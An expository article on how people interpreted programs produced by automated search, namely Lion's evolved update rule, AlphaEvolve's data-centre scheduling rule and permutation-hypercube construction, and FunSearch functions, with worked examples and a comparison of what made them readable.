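| 13 | `v1 = sqrt(v1)` | part of `update = sign(update)` |
| 14 | `update = update / v1` | part of `update = sign(update)` |
| 15 | `wd = lr * 0.46` | part of `weight_decay = weight * λ` |
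| 16 | `v1 = square(v1)` | no effect |
| 17 | `wd = wd * w` | part of `weight_decay = weight * λ` |
| 18 | `m = cosh(update)` | no effect on later steps |
| 19 | `lr = tan(1.457)` | no effect |
| 20 | `update = update + wd` | `update = update + weight_decay` |
| 21 | `lr = cos(v845)` | no effect |

An automatic tool found the eight idle statements by tracing which ones the outputs depended on. For example, statements 3, 10 and 21 compute a new value for `lr` that nothing uses.

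The tool couldn't remove statement 18, because the program returns `m`. But the next training step overwrites `m` in statement 7, and only the idle statement 2 uses the old value before then, so `m` doesn't need to be stored. Lion's main practical advantage is that it therefore keeps one number per weight, where AdamW keeps two. The search's score didn't reward saving memory, and the saving became available only when people simplified the program.

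Statements 1 and 6 do affect the result. Statement 1 scales down the whole gradient if its length exceeds `lr`. Statement 6 applies the arcsine, which barely changes small numbers (the arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002). Chen and colleagues removed both because networks trained just as well without them. They found this by experiment, so it might not hold for tasks they didn't try.

Statements 8, 13 and 14 divide `m` by the square root of its square. The result is 1 if `m` is positive and −1 if it is negative, so a single call to `sign` can replace all three. The only difference is at zero, where the division is undefined and `sign` gives 0. The search could have used `sign`, since it was among the available functions. The longer version is probably left over from AdamW, which also divides by a square root.

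Statements 7 and 9 take a little algebra. The first sets `m` to 0.1g + 0.9v. If the constant in the second is rounded to 1.1, the new `v` is

−0.1g + 1.1(0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v,

which is an ordinary running average of the gradients. Chen and colleagues give these rounded figures. With the original constant, 1.109, the result is 0.0018g + 0.9982v, so Lion gives each new gradient more than five times as much weight in this average as the evolved program did. Their published results are for Lion itself, so the rounding doesn't undermine them. But it does mean that Lion is a slightly different optimizer from the one the search found.

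The program people now read and use therefore came from both the search and human editing. Chen and colleagues list the need for manual simplification as a limitation of their method.

### One step of Lion

Write η for the learning rate, λ for the strength of weight decay and m for the momentum, which is the running average that the evolved program kept in `v`. Lion then does the following for each weight w with gradient g:

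- c = 0.9m + 0.1g
- new w = w − η(sign(c) + λw)
- new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Here is one step for three weights, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1:

| w | m | g | c | Change from the sign | Change from weight decay | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.58 | −0.001 | −0.00005 | 0.49895 |
| −2 | −0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0007 | +0.001 | +0.0002 | −1.9988 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | −0.5 | −0.023 | +0.001 | −0.00005 | 0.50095 |

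The first gradient is 2,000 times as large as the second, but apart from weight decay both weights move by exactly 0.001. In the second row, the momentum outweighs the new gradient and determines the direction. In the third, the new gradient is large enough to outweigh the momentum.

Lion uses two different averages, c for the direction and m for the record of past gradients. The newest gradient counts about 11 times as much in c as the one before it, while m changes slowly. Chen and colleagues tried simplifying the program further by using one average for both purposes. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the accuracy of a small network fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

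People had designed optimizers that use the sign function before Lion. A separate evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found a rule that uses signs, though it kept some of AdamW's scaling.

### Results in 2023 and in later comparisons

Lion's clearest gains in 2023 were on images. Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet and reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion, compared with 75.5% with AdamW. On a much bigger image collection, a network trained with Lion matched one twice its size trained with AdamW, with a third to a fifth of the computation. Training an image generator took 2.3 times as many steps with AdamW as with Lion. Google also used Lion for a model that predicts clicks on its search ads.

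The results on text were less consistent. Lion trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW on one small collection of books. On a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), none of three models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights predicted text better when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, another standard optimizer.

Later comparisons on language models suggest that Lion is close to AdamW but not generally better. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers separately, because settings that suit one can be poor for another. For instance, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. On models with 130 to 520 million weights, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, treat the weights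 of a layer as a matrix instead of handling each weight separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that Lion's performance depends heavily on batch size. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and if the noise flips its sign, Lion can take a full step in the wrong direction. On a model with 124 million weights, Lion could beat AdamW with large batches, and also when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training. On a model with 720 million weights, it fell behind even with large batches. The original search had scored programs with batches of only 64 examples, yet Chen and colleagues found that Lion did best with batches of 4,096 when training an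 image classifier.

They also reported that Lion was less sensitive to its settings than AdamW in tests with one image classifier. Work on language models suggests the opposite. In *PowerStep* (2026), Lion came close to AdamW at the lower learning rate that Lion's creators recommend, but became unstable at the rate that suited AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, explains that the learning rate is particularly important for Lion because that rate directly sets how far every weight moves.

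None of these later comparisons repeated the image experiments, where Lion had done best. For language models, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls AdamW the standard optimizer and says the evidence favours Muon for large-scale initial training. Lion may be more useful combined with another optimizer. *LionMuon* (2026) takes one Muon step in every two or five, with Lion steps, which need less computation, in between. On models with 124 and 355 million weights, the combination reached a lower loss than Muon, Lion or AdamW alone.

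### What Lion optimizes

The search had shown that Lion worked on certain tasks, but gave no reason to expect it to work in general. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, supplied one later in 2023. This was a separate group, at the University of Texas at Austin. They showed that Lion with weight decay λ solves the following problem:

minimise the loss, subject to every weight being between −1/λ and 1/λ.

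Rearranging the update rule shows where the limits come from:

new w = (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ × (−sign(c)/λ)

Each step moves a weight a fraction ηλ of the way towards one of two limits, 1/λ or −1/λ. In the example above, the limits are 10 and −10 and the fraction is 0.0001. The first weight starts at 0.5 and moves towards −10, which is 10.5 away, so it changes by 0.0001 × −10.5 = −0.00105, as in the table. As long as ηλ is at most 1, a step can't go past the limit it moves towards, so a weight between the limits stays there and a weight outside them gets closer at every step. This argument is easy to find in the six-line program but would be very hard to see in the original 21 lines.

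Chen, Liu and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with λ = 10. Within about 200 steps, all the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1.

It is harder to show that Lion also reduces the loss, because the loss can rise along the way. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as a process runs. For weights inside the limits, it is the loss plus a positive constant times the sum of

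|m| + λwm

over all the weights. No term in this sum is negative, because λw is between −1 and 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues found the function by working backwards from known inequalities "with some guesswork", and proved that it never increases in an idealised version of Lion with infinitely small steps.

Their result is weaker for steps of ordinary size. It assumes a smooth loss and exact gradients, while real training estimates gradients from batches. It also guarantees only that Lion gets close to a point where small permitted changes no longer reduce the loss, and the loss there may not be the lowest possible. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) and *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) later proved how fast Lion approaches such a point. Their results for the unconstrained problem assume weight decay so weak that the weights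 never reach the limits.

The analysis helps people think about how to choose λ. Weight decay only speeds up training if the limits leave room for the best weights, but limits that are too tight raise the final loss. Experiments on the same kind of image classifier showed such a threshold. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) builds on the theory with a rule that shrinks a weight only when the optimizer is already moving it towards zero. With this change, the Lyapunov function no longer contains the limits.

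Chen, Liu and colleagues also replaced the sign function with other functions and worked out which problem each resulting optimizer solves. Muon, which came from a different line of research, belongs to this family. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) used the theory to show that Muon with weight decay limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The theory people developed to explain Lion thus helped them understand Muon, a faster optimizer that the search hadn't found.

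It is still unclear why a search that scored only accuracy returned a program with such a neat mathematical description. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of search space may have made such programs likely. That seems plausible, since the search started from AdamW, which already contained momentum and the kind of weight decay that produces the limits.

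## AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and a construction with permutations

In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that can change whole files of code instead of a single function. It has produced a seven-line rule that takes about a minute to read. People learned far more from another of its programs, which was long and cluttered and took a group of mathematicians several days to understand.

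### Larger programs and stronger LLMs

Before a run, people mark each block of code that the LLM may change with special comments before and after it. Everything outside the blocks is the skeleton. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the evolved code can run to hundreds of lines in any programming language. They put FunSearch's usual limit at 10 to 20 lines, so FunSearch's 40-line function for the cap set problem was unusually long.

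The LLM usually returns a set of edits rather than a new program. Each edit quotes a passage of the current code and gives its replacement. In Novikov and colleagues' example, the LLM first explains in ordinary language that the current network is too small and that it will add layers. Readers therefore get a stated reason for the change, but they can't assume that this is why the score rose.

Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve benefits from larger LLMs. It used two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. A run needs thousands of programs, compared with about a million for FunSearch, so the evaluator can run for hours on each one. The prompt can include research papers and the results of earlier programs. AlphaEvolve can also combine several scores, one of which can be another LLM's rating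 of the program's simplicity.

In one run, AlphaEvolve added about 150 lines to a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, including random noise, extra penalties and schedules for changing both. Programs evolved this way found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. People wanted the multiplication method from that run, and the 150 lines were only a tool for finding it.

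Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends showing the LLM the fixed code as well as the block for complex tasks, which FunSearch didn't do for cap sets. Google's add-ons for coding assistants are more limited than the original system. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, they handle only Python, and Google has tested them on only one block at a time.

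### The scheduling rule

Google's Borg system assigns incoming jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs some processing power (CPU) and some memory, so this is online bin packing with two sizes per item instead of one. The second size creates a new kind of waste, because when a machine runs out of CPU, no job can use its remaining memory. Engineers call this memory stranded.

Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve and started from the rule that Google already had. The evaluator was a simulator that used records of past workloads. The search returned this function:

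```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Here `required` is what the job needs and `free` is what a machine has available. Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and the function ranks only those, so a poor ranking can waste resources but can't put a job on a machine that can't run it. Borg then picks the machine with the highest score, although it also takes other objectives into account.

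Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Free on the machine | Share of free CPU used | Share of free memory used | Score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = −4 | nothing |
| 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −(0.8 + 0.25 + 0.31 + 3.2) = −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |

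The 5-core machine comes last because of the formula's final two terms. They are a ratio and its inverse, so they add up to 2 when the job uses equal shares of a machine's free CPU and memory, and to more when the shares differ. Equal shares leave the machine's free CPU and memory in the same proportion as before. On the 5-core machine, the job would leave one core and 48 gigabytes of memory free, and much of that memory would probably be stranded.

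The last two terms can outweigh the first two completely. The first two add up to at most 2, because the job has to fit, and the last two add up to exactly 2 when the shares are equal, so a machine with equal shares never scores below −4. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the last two terms alone exceed 4, and any machine with equal shares scores higher.

The first two terms are more surprising. They lower the score as the job takes up more of a machine's free resources, so the rule picks the emptier of two equally balanced machines. It even ranks a machine that the job would leave half empty above one that it would fill exactly. FunSearch's bin-packing rules favored exact fits. Novikov and colleagues don't explain AlphaEvolve's preference. Perhaps it does little harm because Google's machines are running anyway, so using an emptier one doesn't open a new bin.

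Each "residual" variable is what the job needs divided by what is free, which gives the share that the job uses up. A reader who relied on the name would think it meant what is left over, and would wrongly conclude that the first two terms favour tight fits. The rule contains only ratios, so unlike FunSearch's thresholds it works the same way whatever the units.

The new rule beat the old one in simulations of recent workloads that the search hadn't used, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in use for over a year. These are the company's own measurements. Novikov and colleagues don't print the old rule, so readers can't tell which of the four terms the search added.

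Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to score the machines. Novikov and colleagues say that the code performed better, but they give no figures. They also say that the code is easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy, which matters in a system that must not fail. This is easy to believe, since the rule is only seven lines of arithmetic. An engineer can see, for example, that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero. But neither the paper nor the announcement describes anything that people learned from the rule and then used elsewhere.

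### Hypercubes of permutations

The permutations case began with a question in pure mathematics. Williamson (2026) tells the story briefly in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), including Williamson, give the details and the proof in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*. Ellenberg had also worked on FunSearch.

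A permutation is an ordering of n numbers. An inversion is a pair of numbers with the larger one first, so 0213 has one inversion (2 comes before 1) and 3120 has five. One permutation is below another in the Bruhat order if a series of swaps, each increasing the number of inversions, turns the first into the second. The interval between two permutations contains both of them and every permutation above one and below the other.

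A hypercube of dimension d has 2ᵈ points, one for each setting of d independent switches. The interval from 0213 to 3120 is a hypercube of dimension 4. It contains the 16 permutations that have one of the numbers 0 and 1, and one of the numbers 2 and 3, in each half. Its four switches are:

- whether the first two entries are in the wrong order
- whether the last two entries are in the wrong order
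- whether 1 comes before 0
- whether 3 comes before 2

All four are off in 0213 and on in 3120. Each can change without affecting the others. For instance, swapping the first two entries of 0213 gives 2013, where 0 still comes before 1 because they are in different halves.

The group wanted to know how large such a hypercube can be. A simple construction gives dimension n − 1, and earlier work had reached about 1.5n. Larger hypercubes seemed rare. Among the permutations of seven numbers, 93% of the intervals whose ends differ by three inversions are hypercubes. For a difference of nine, only 64 of 313,063 intervals are, and for larger differences there are none. One might have guessed from this that the dimension never grows much faster than n.

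### What FunSearch found

The evaluator scored each pair of permutations by its d-invariant, a number that comes from a polynomial associated with the pair. The d-invariant is quick to compute and equals the dimension if the interval is a hypercube. The group's own best construction gave 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and they didn't know whether a better one existed.

They tried FunSearch first, with a small, cheap LLM, and spent about $10. The search started from a program that returned two copies of the identity permutation, which has all the numbers in order. Within half an hour it found programs whose d-invariant grew like 2n for many values of n, even when the evaluator had tested them on only one value. This is unusual because programs evolved for one problem size often do badly on others.

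The group then improved one of these programs by reading it. A version evolved for n = 11 started a range of numbers at `n//3`, which is n divided by 3 and rounded down. It did badly for n = 13, but a new run that started from it soon found a better version that used `n//4` instead. Both `11//3` and `13//4` equal 3. The group tried different starting points by hand, and 3 seemed to be the best for every n. With the starting point fixed at 3, the program gave 2n − 5 for both odd and even n.

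This equalled the group's own construction for odd n and fell one short for even n. Williamson recalls that FunSearch found hypercubes of much larger dimension than expected, but by these figures it hadn't beaten the group's construction.

### AlphaEvolve's program

The group then used AlphaEvolve, which at the time ran only inside Google DeepMind. The evaluator now computed the d-invariant for every n from 10 to 50 and averaged the results, so a program had to work for many sizes to score well. In the prompt, the group gave the known bounds and asked for a general construction instead of a search.

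After several hours, the best programs' results exceeded 2n − 5 for most n but still seemed to grow like 2n. The group left AlphaEvolve running overnight, and it found a program whose results appeared to grow faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and the LLM calls would have cost about $70 at public prices.

Only a small part of the winning program contributed to its result. The group believes the program's routine for simulated annealing, a kind of random search, almost never runs. The program also searched a large class of recursive constructions but always used the same one. The group had not asked AlphaEvolve to keep its code short, as they had with FunSearch.

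The results themselves had a pattern. Whenever n doubled, the d-invariant doubled and then increased by the old n. For powers of 2 this gives:

| n | The group's earlier construction | AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |

Williamson describes the next step as "decompiling" the program into something with human meaning, which took several days. For powers of 2, the working part turned out to have a simple description. Number the positions from 0 and write each position in binary. Reversing the digits gives the entry of the first permutation, and then changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 gives the entry of the second. With eight numbers, it works like this:

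| Position | In binary | Reversed | First permutation | Digits changed | Second permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | 0 | 111 | 7 |
| 1 | 001 | 100 | 4 | 011 | 3 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 | 2 | 101 | 5 |
| 3 | 011 | 110 | 6 | 001 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 001 | 1 | 110 | 6 |
| 5 | 101 | 101 | 5 | 010 | 2 |
| 6 | 110 | 011 | 3 | 100 | 4 |
| 7 | 111 | 111 | 7 | 000 | 0 |

The group already had this pair, 04261537 and 73516240, from their earlier work on eight numbers, but they hadn't noticed the binary pattern. They say they saw it only because a program now produced such pairs for binary numbers of any length. This is unusually direct evidence that a program can reveal something people miss in a list. They might also have noticed the pattern in lists for 16 and 32 numbers, but they didn't have those lists until the program produced them.

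AlphaEvolve had tried bit reversal earlier in the run and dropped it. The logs contain programs that produced exactly these permutations when n was a power of 2 but scored very badly at other sizes. Only two of the 41 test sizes, 16 and 32, are powers of 2, so these programs had low average scores, and the final program didn't descend from them. The group realised afterwards that a different scoring rule would have kept them. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as n increases, so the evaluator could have given a program credit at each n for its best result at any size up to n.

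### From the program to a theorem

The group now had two permutations for every power of 2, but they still had to work out what lies between them. For 8 and 16 numbers, they computed a polynomial and found that it had the same form as for hypercubes. They expected a proof to be difficult, because it is usually hard even to count the permutations in an interval.

A simple description of the permutations in the interval made it possible. A permutation of eight numbers corresponds to eight points on an 8 × 8 grid, with one in each row and column. The grid can be cut into rectangles of eight squares, either all 2 wide and 4 high or all 4 wide and 2 high. The permutation is "dyadically well distributed" if every rectangle contains exactly one point, whichever way the grid is cut.

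The first bit-reversal permutation has this property. A rectangle's columns determine the first digits of the position, and its rows determine the first digits of the entry, which are the position's last digits in reverse order. Together these give all three digits of the position, so the rectangle contains exactly one point. The second permutation has the property for the same reason.

Ellenberg and colleagues proved that, for every power of 2, the interval consists of exactly the dyadically well-distributed permutations and is a hypercube. Each switch corresponds to a rectangle of twice the size, which for eight numbers means 16 squares. Each rectangle contains exactly two points, and its switch is on if the left point is higher. There are four rectangles of each shape (2 × 8, 4 × 4 and 8 × 2), giving 12 switches.

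Swapping the two entries in a switch's rectangle changes that switch. The rectangle contains no other points, so none can lie between these two, and the swap changes the number of inversions by exactly one. The other switches stay as they are. Any other rectangle of 16 squares contains at most one of the two points that moved, so at least one of its points stays in place, and that point determines the state of its switch. The new permutation is still dyadically well distributed.

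The 12 switches also determine the whole permutation. For any column, the switch of the 2 × 8 rectangle containing it rules out four of the eight rows. A second switch rules out two more, and a third rules out one, leaving one row for the point. The hypercube therefore has 2¹² = 4,096 points.

For n = 2ᵐ, the dimension is m × 2ᵐ⁻¹, or half of n log₂ n. Since there are only n! permutations, no hypercube can have a dimension above n log₂ n. The new hypercubes therefore have at least half the largest possible dimension, while the gap between the earlier ones and the maximum widens as n grows.

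The permutations were already well known in another field. Dividing the entries of the first one by n gives the van der Corput sequence, which spreads points evenly between 0 and 1. People use point sets with one point in every rectangle to estimate integrals, for example in finance. Researchers had already counted these sets. The group searched AlphaEvolve's logs for signs that it had taken the permutations from this literature and found only some mentions of bit reversal. Nobody seems to have noticed before that these point sets form an interval in the Bruhat order.

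The d-invariant also counts the "frozen variables" of certain geometric spaces called open Richardson varieties. Mathematicians at first thought this number could be at most n − 1, but the new examples reach half of n log₂ n. The construction also works in other bases. In base 3, the condition for nine numbers is the same as the Sudoku rule for the nine copies of any digit, which must occupy one square in each row, column and 3 × 3 box.

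### How often people could interpret the results

Ellenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the permutations were an unusually good case. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. They don't say how many of the resulting programs people could interpret, but whether a program was interpretable depended largely on what kind of program they had asked for.

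Georgiev and colleagues usually asked for a program that searches for a good construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The program's score is that of the best object it finds, and each new program can start from the best object so far. This makes good use of expensive LLM calls, because one program can test millions of candidates. But the final object often comes from a chain of different search programs, which they say are hard for people to interpret, although people can still study the object itself.

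In what the researchers call generalizer mode, the program has to construct an object for any size, as in the permutations case. This is harder for AlphaEvolve but led to some of the results that excited the researchers most. They showed AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small sizes, to get programs that people could interpret and that worked for many sizes.

One such result concerned Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set contains, for every point of a finite grid, a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The aim is to make the set small. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and some random choices, and got a smaller set than any known before. Terence Tao, one of the four, wrote a separate paper with the proof.

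On another problem, AlphaEvolve's output exposed a mistake in the researchers' reasoning. The problem concerns polynomials of degree n whose roots add up to zero. The aim is to maximize the sum of the fourth powers of the critical points, where the derivative is zero, divided by the same sum for the roots. The researchers believed that this ratio could be as high as (n − 2)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 5, but for odd n, the polynomials that AlphaEvolve found never reached that value.

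When the researchers examined those polynomials, they saw that their argument gave the exact limit only if all the roots could have the same size, but five real roots of the same size can't add up to zero. The polynomials came as close as possible. For example, one with the roots 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3 has the critical points 2, 2, −1 and −3, so the ratio is 114/210, or about 0.54. The researchers conjectured a corresponding limit for every odd n above 4, which the mathematician Tang later proved.

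People also have to do a lot of work before the search produces a program they can read. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, and they got much better results when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

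Following a whole run is harder still. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) showed eight engineers and graduate students 50 programs from ShinkaEvolve. The participants consistently said that they couldn't tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. Two of them found the LLM's own descriptions of its changes the most helpful, although the display made these easy to miss. One of the paper's authors, an experienced user of the system, routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. However, the participants had about an hour each, while Ellenberg's group spent days on one program.

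Some of the best constructions are still hard to understand. In one problem, the aim is to choose a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2 so that the density of the sum of two independent draws has the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. A density with a short formula, 1/√(2x + 1/2) for x between −1/4 and 1/4, lowers the peak to π/2, or about 1.571, and people once conjectured that this was the minimum.

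AlphaEvolve found a distribution with a peak of 1.5032. It is a series of steps with highly irregular heights, and Georgiev and colleagues give no simpler description of it. Damek Davis tried several other optimisation methods and couldn't improve on it. Georgiev and colleagues think this may be because the best solutions are so irregular. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve's best function has 50,000 steps and is difficult to plot.

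## Which features made these programs readable

The programs that people learned from range from a few lines of Python to a long, cluttered file. Some were found without an LLM, by AlphaDev and by the search that produced Lion. The last column of the table shows whether reading confirmed that a program was correct, produced a restatement or led to reuse. Line counts for FunSearch's functions include the final `return`.

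| Program | Length and language | What people fixed in advance | LLM | What people changed afterwards | Result of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, 512-vector cap set | about 40 lines of Python | greedy construction | yes | names, comments, unused lines | restatement |
| FunSearch, I(12,7) | 11 lines of Python | greedy construction | yes | names, comments, unused lines | reuse: a search for larger sets |
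| FunSearch, admissible set of 43,596 vectors | 13 lines of Python | greedy construction, symmetry | yes | names, comments, unused lines | none published |
| FunSearch, OR packing rule | 24 lines of Python | choosing the highest-scoring bin | yes | names, comments, unused lines | restatement, then reuse in simpler rules |
| FunSearch, Weibull packing rule | 4 lines of Python | choosing the highest-scoring bin | yes | names, comments, unused lines | approximate restatement |
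| AlphaDev, sorting three numbers | 17 assembly instructions | allowed instructions, some rules on their order | no | nothing, but they wrote a C++ version | confirmation, restatement, reuse in a library |
| AlphaDev, decoder | 27 assembly instructions | allowed instructions | no | nothing reported | confirmation of one trick |
| Lion | 21 assignments in Python-like code | available functions, AdamW as the start | no | cut it to six statements | restatement, then reuse in a theory that covers Muon |
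| AlphaEvolve, scheduling rule | 7 lines of Python | ruling out machines without room | yes | nothing reported | easier checking, according to Google |
| AlphaEvolve, permutations | long, with a small working part | the evaluator, a request for a general construction | yes | extracted the working part | restatement, then reuse in a theorem |

No single column separates the programs that taught people something from those that didn't.

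### Short programs

Shorter programs weren't always easier to understand. The Weibull rule is the shortest program in the table, but people had to run experiments to find out what it did. People learned more from the long permutations program than from most of the others. FunSearch's second program for I(12,7) had 22 lines, twice as many as the first, but the team found it clearer.

A short program does take less time to trace, so a reader can soon work out what it does with one input. It is harder to see why its output is good. The function for the set of 43,596 vectors is an example. Each vector has 21 entries, of which 15 are nonzero. This is the function's main loop, without a variable that is always 0 and with the numbers 21 and 15 filled in:

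```python
for i in range(21):
    y = (el[(i + 1) % 21] - el[i]) % 21
    z = (el[(i + 2) % 21] - el[i]) % 21
    p = el[i - 1] + 1
    u = el[i - 2] + 1
    v = el[(i + 3) % 21] + 1
    score += 3*p*p*(p + 15) + 16*p*p - 28*p + 2*p*v*(p + 15)
    score += 14*v*z + v*(u + 15) + u + 48*u*y + 14*u*z
```

The variable `y` is the change from one entry to the next, modulo 21, so a rise of 1 gives 1 and a fall of 1 gives 20. The term `48*u*y` can be larger than any other, and it adds at least 912 for a fall and at most 288 for a rise. So the function tends to favour vectors in which many entries are followed by smaller ones. It isn't clear why taking vectors in this order produces such a large admissible set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the function with only the size of the set and the bound that follows from it.

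The code contains a clue that the set may be symmetric. It treats all 21 positions alike and wraps around at the ends, so moving every entry three places along doesn't change the priority. The skeleton divides the positions into seven groups of three, and this move shifts each group to the next one's place. If the set had the same symmetry, its vectors would come in families of seven, and its size would be a multiple of 7. Its size is 43,596, which is 7 × 6,228. The function for the set of 237,984 vectors also treats all positions alike. There the positions form eight groups, and 237,984 is 8 × 29,748. Two unrelated numbers would be divisible by 7 and 8 respectively about once in 56 tries, so this is only a hint. The way the skeleton breaks ties could also destroy the symmetry, and only a check of the vectors themselves would settle the question.

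The FunSearch team left a simpler function unexplained too, although a little algebra explains part of it. The function chooses code words for a noisy channel with nine symbols, which form a ring. The receiver may mistake a symbol for either of its neighbours. Two words are safe to use together if, in at least one position, their symbols are two or more steps apart. The aim is to find as many words as possible that are all safe together. For words of three symbols x, y and z, the function computes

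s = (x + 2y + 4z) mod 9

priority = s + (2z − 4x + y) mod 9

The second part of the priority equals 5s modulo 9, because 5x + 10y + 20z and −4x + y + 2z differ by a multiple of 9. The priority therefore depends only on s and is highest when s is 7. The skeleton starts with the 81 words for which s is 7.

Suppose the receiver could confuse two of these words. Their symbols would then differ by a, b and c, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, and a + 2b + 4c would be a multiple of 9. But this sum is between −7 and 7, so it would have to be 0, which happens only when a, b and c are all 0 and the words are identical. The sum also takes every value from −7 to 7, so the receiver could confuse any other word with one of the 81. The skeleton therefore can't add any more words and stops at 81, the best known size.

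Romera-Paredes and colleagues called this program surprisingly simple and hoped that mathematicians would analyse it. It also matches the best known sizes with four to seven symbols, cases that the argument above doesn't cover. "None published" in the table may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard.

### Rewards for short, simple or fast code

The cases don't show clearly whether rewarding short code makes programs more readable. AlphaDev's sorting search penalised every instruction, and FunSearch gave shorter programs a slight advantage. The searches that produced Lion and the permutations didn't reward short code, and people had to shorten the results themselves. Rewarding speed can even make programs longer, as it did with AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution to the Buttons problem.

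Research on how people and animals learn from rewards provides better evidence. In these experiments, a subject repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward that depends on the choice. Scientists then write a small program that predicts the next choice from the earlier ones. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to write such programs. For each of three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had designed.

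An overlapping team then measured how the accuracy of such programs trades off against their complexity. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used AlphaEvolve on five sets of data from humans, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. They measured complexity as Halstead effort, which is the product of two numbers:

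- volume: the total number of symbols in the program, times the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols
- difficulty: half the number of distinct operators, times the average number of times each variable or constant appears

The first search rewarded only accurate predictions. Its best programs did about as well as neural networks overall, but had 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the human-designed models and 2.7 times as many lines. A second search then looked for the simplest program that kept a given share of the improvement over the human-designed model:

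| Share of the improvement to keep | Halstead effort, compared with the most accurate program | The researchers' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 30% | often impossible to understand fully |
| at least 75% | 14% | possible to understand with moderate effort |
| at least 50% | 9.8% | easy to understand |

The simplest evolved programs had 59% of the Halstead effort of the human-designed models. Across all levels of complexity, 54 of the 58 evolved programs predicted choices significantly better than the human-designed models.

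This is the clearest evidence that a reward for simplicity makes programs easier to read, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers judged readability themselves. They also had another LLM rewrite the simplified programs, but not the most accurate ones, with clearer organisation and comments, so it is fairer to compare the rows of the table with each other than with the original programs. To check that rewriting hadn't changed what a program did, they ran both versions on 100 random sequences of ten choices and compared the outputs.

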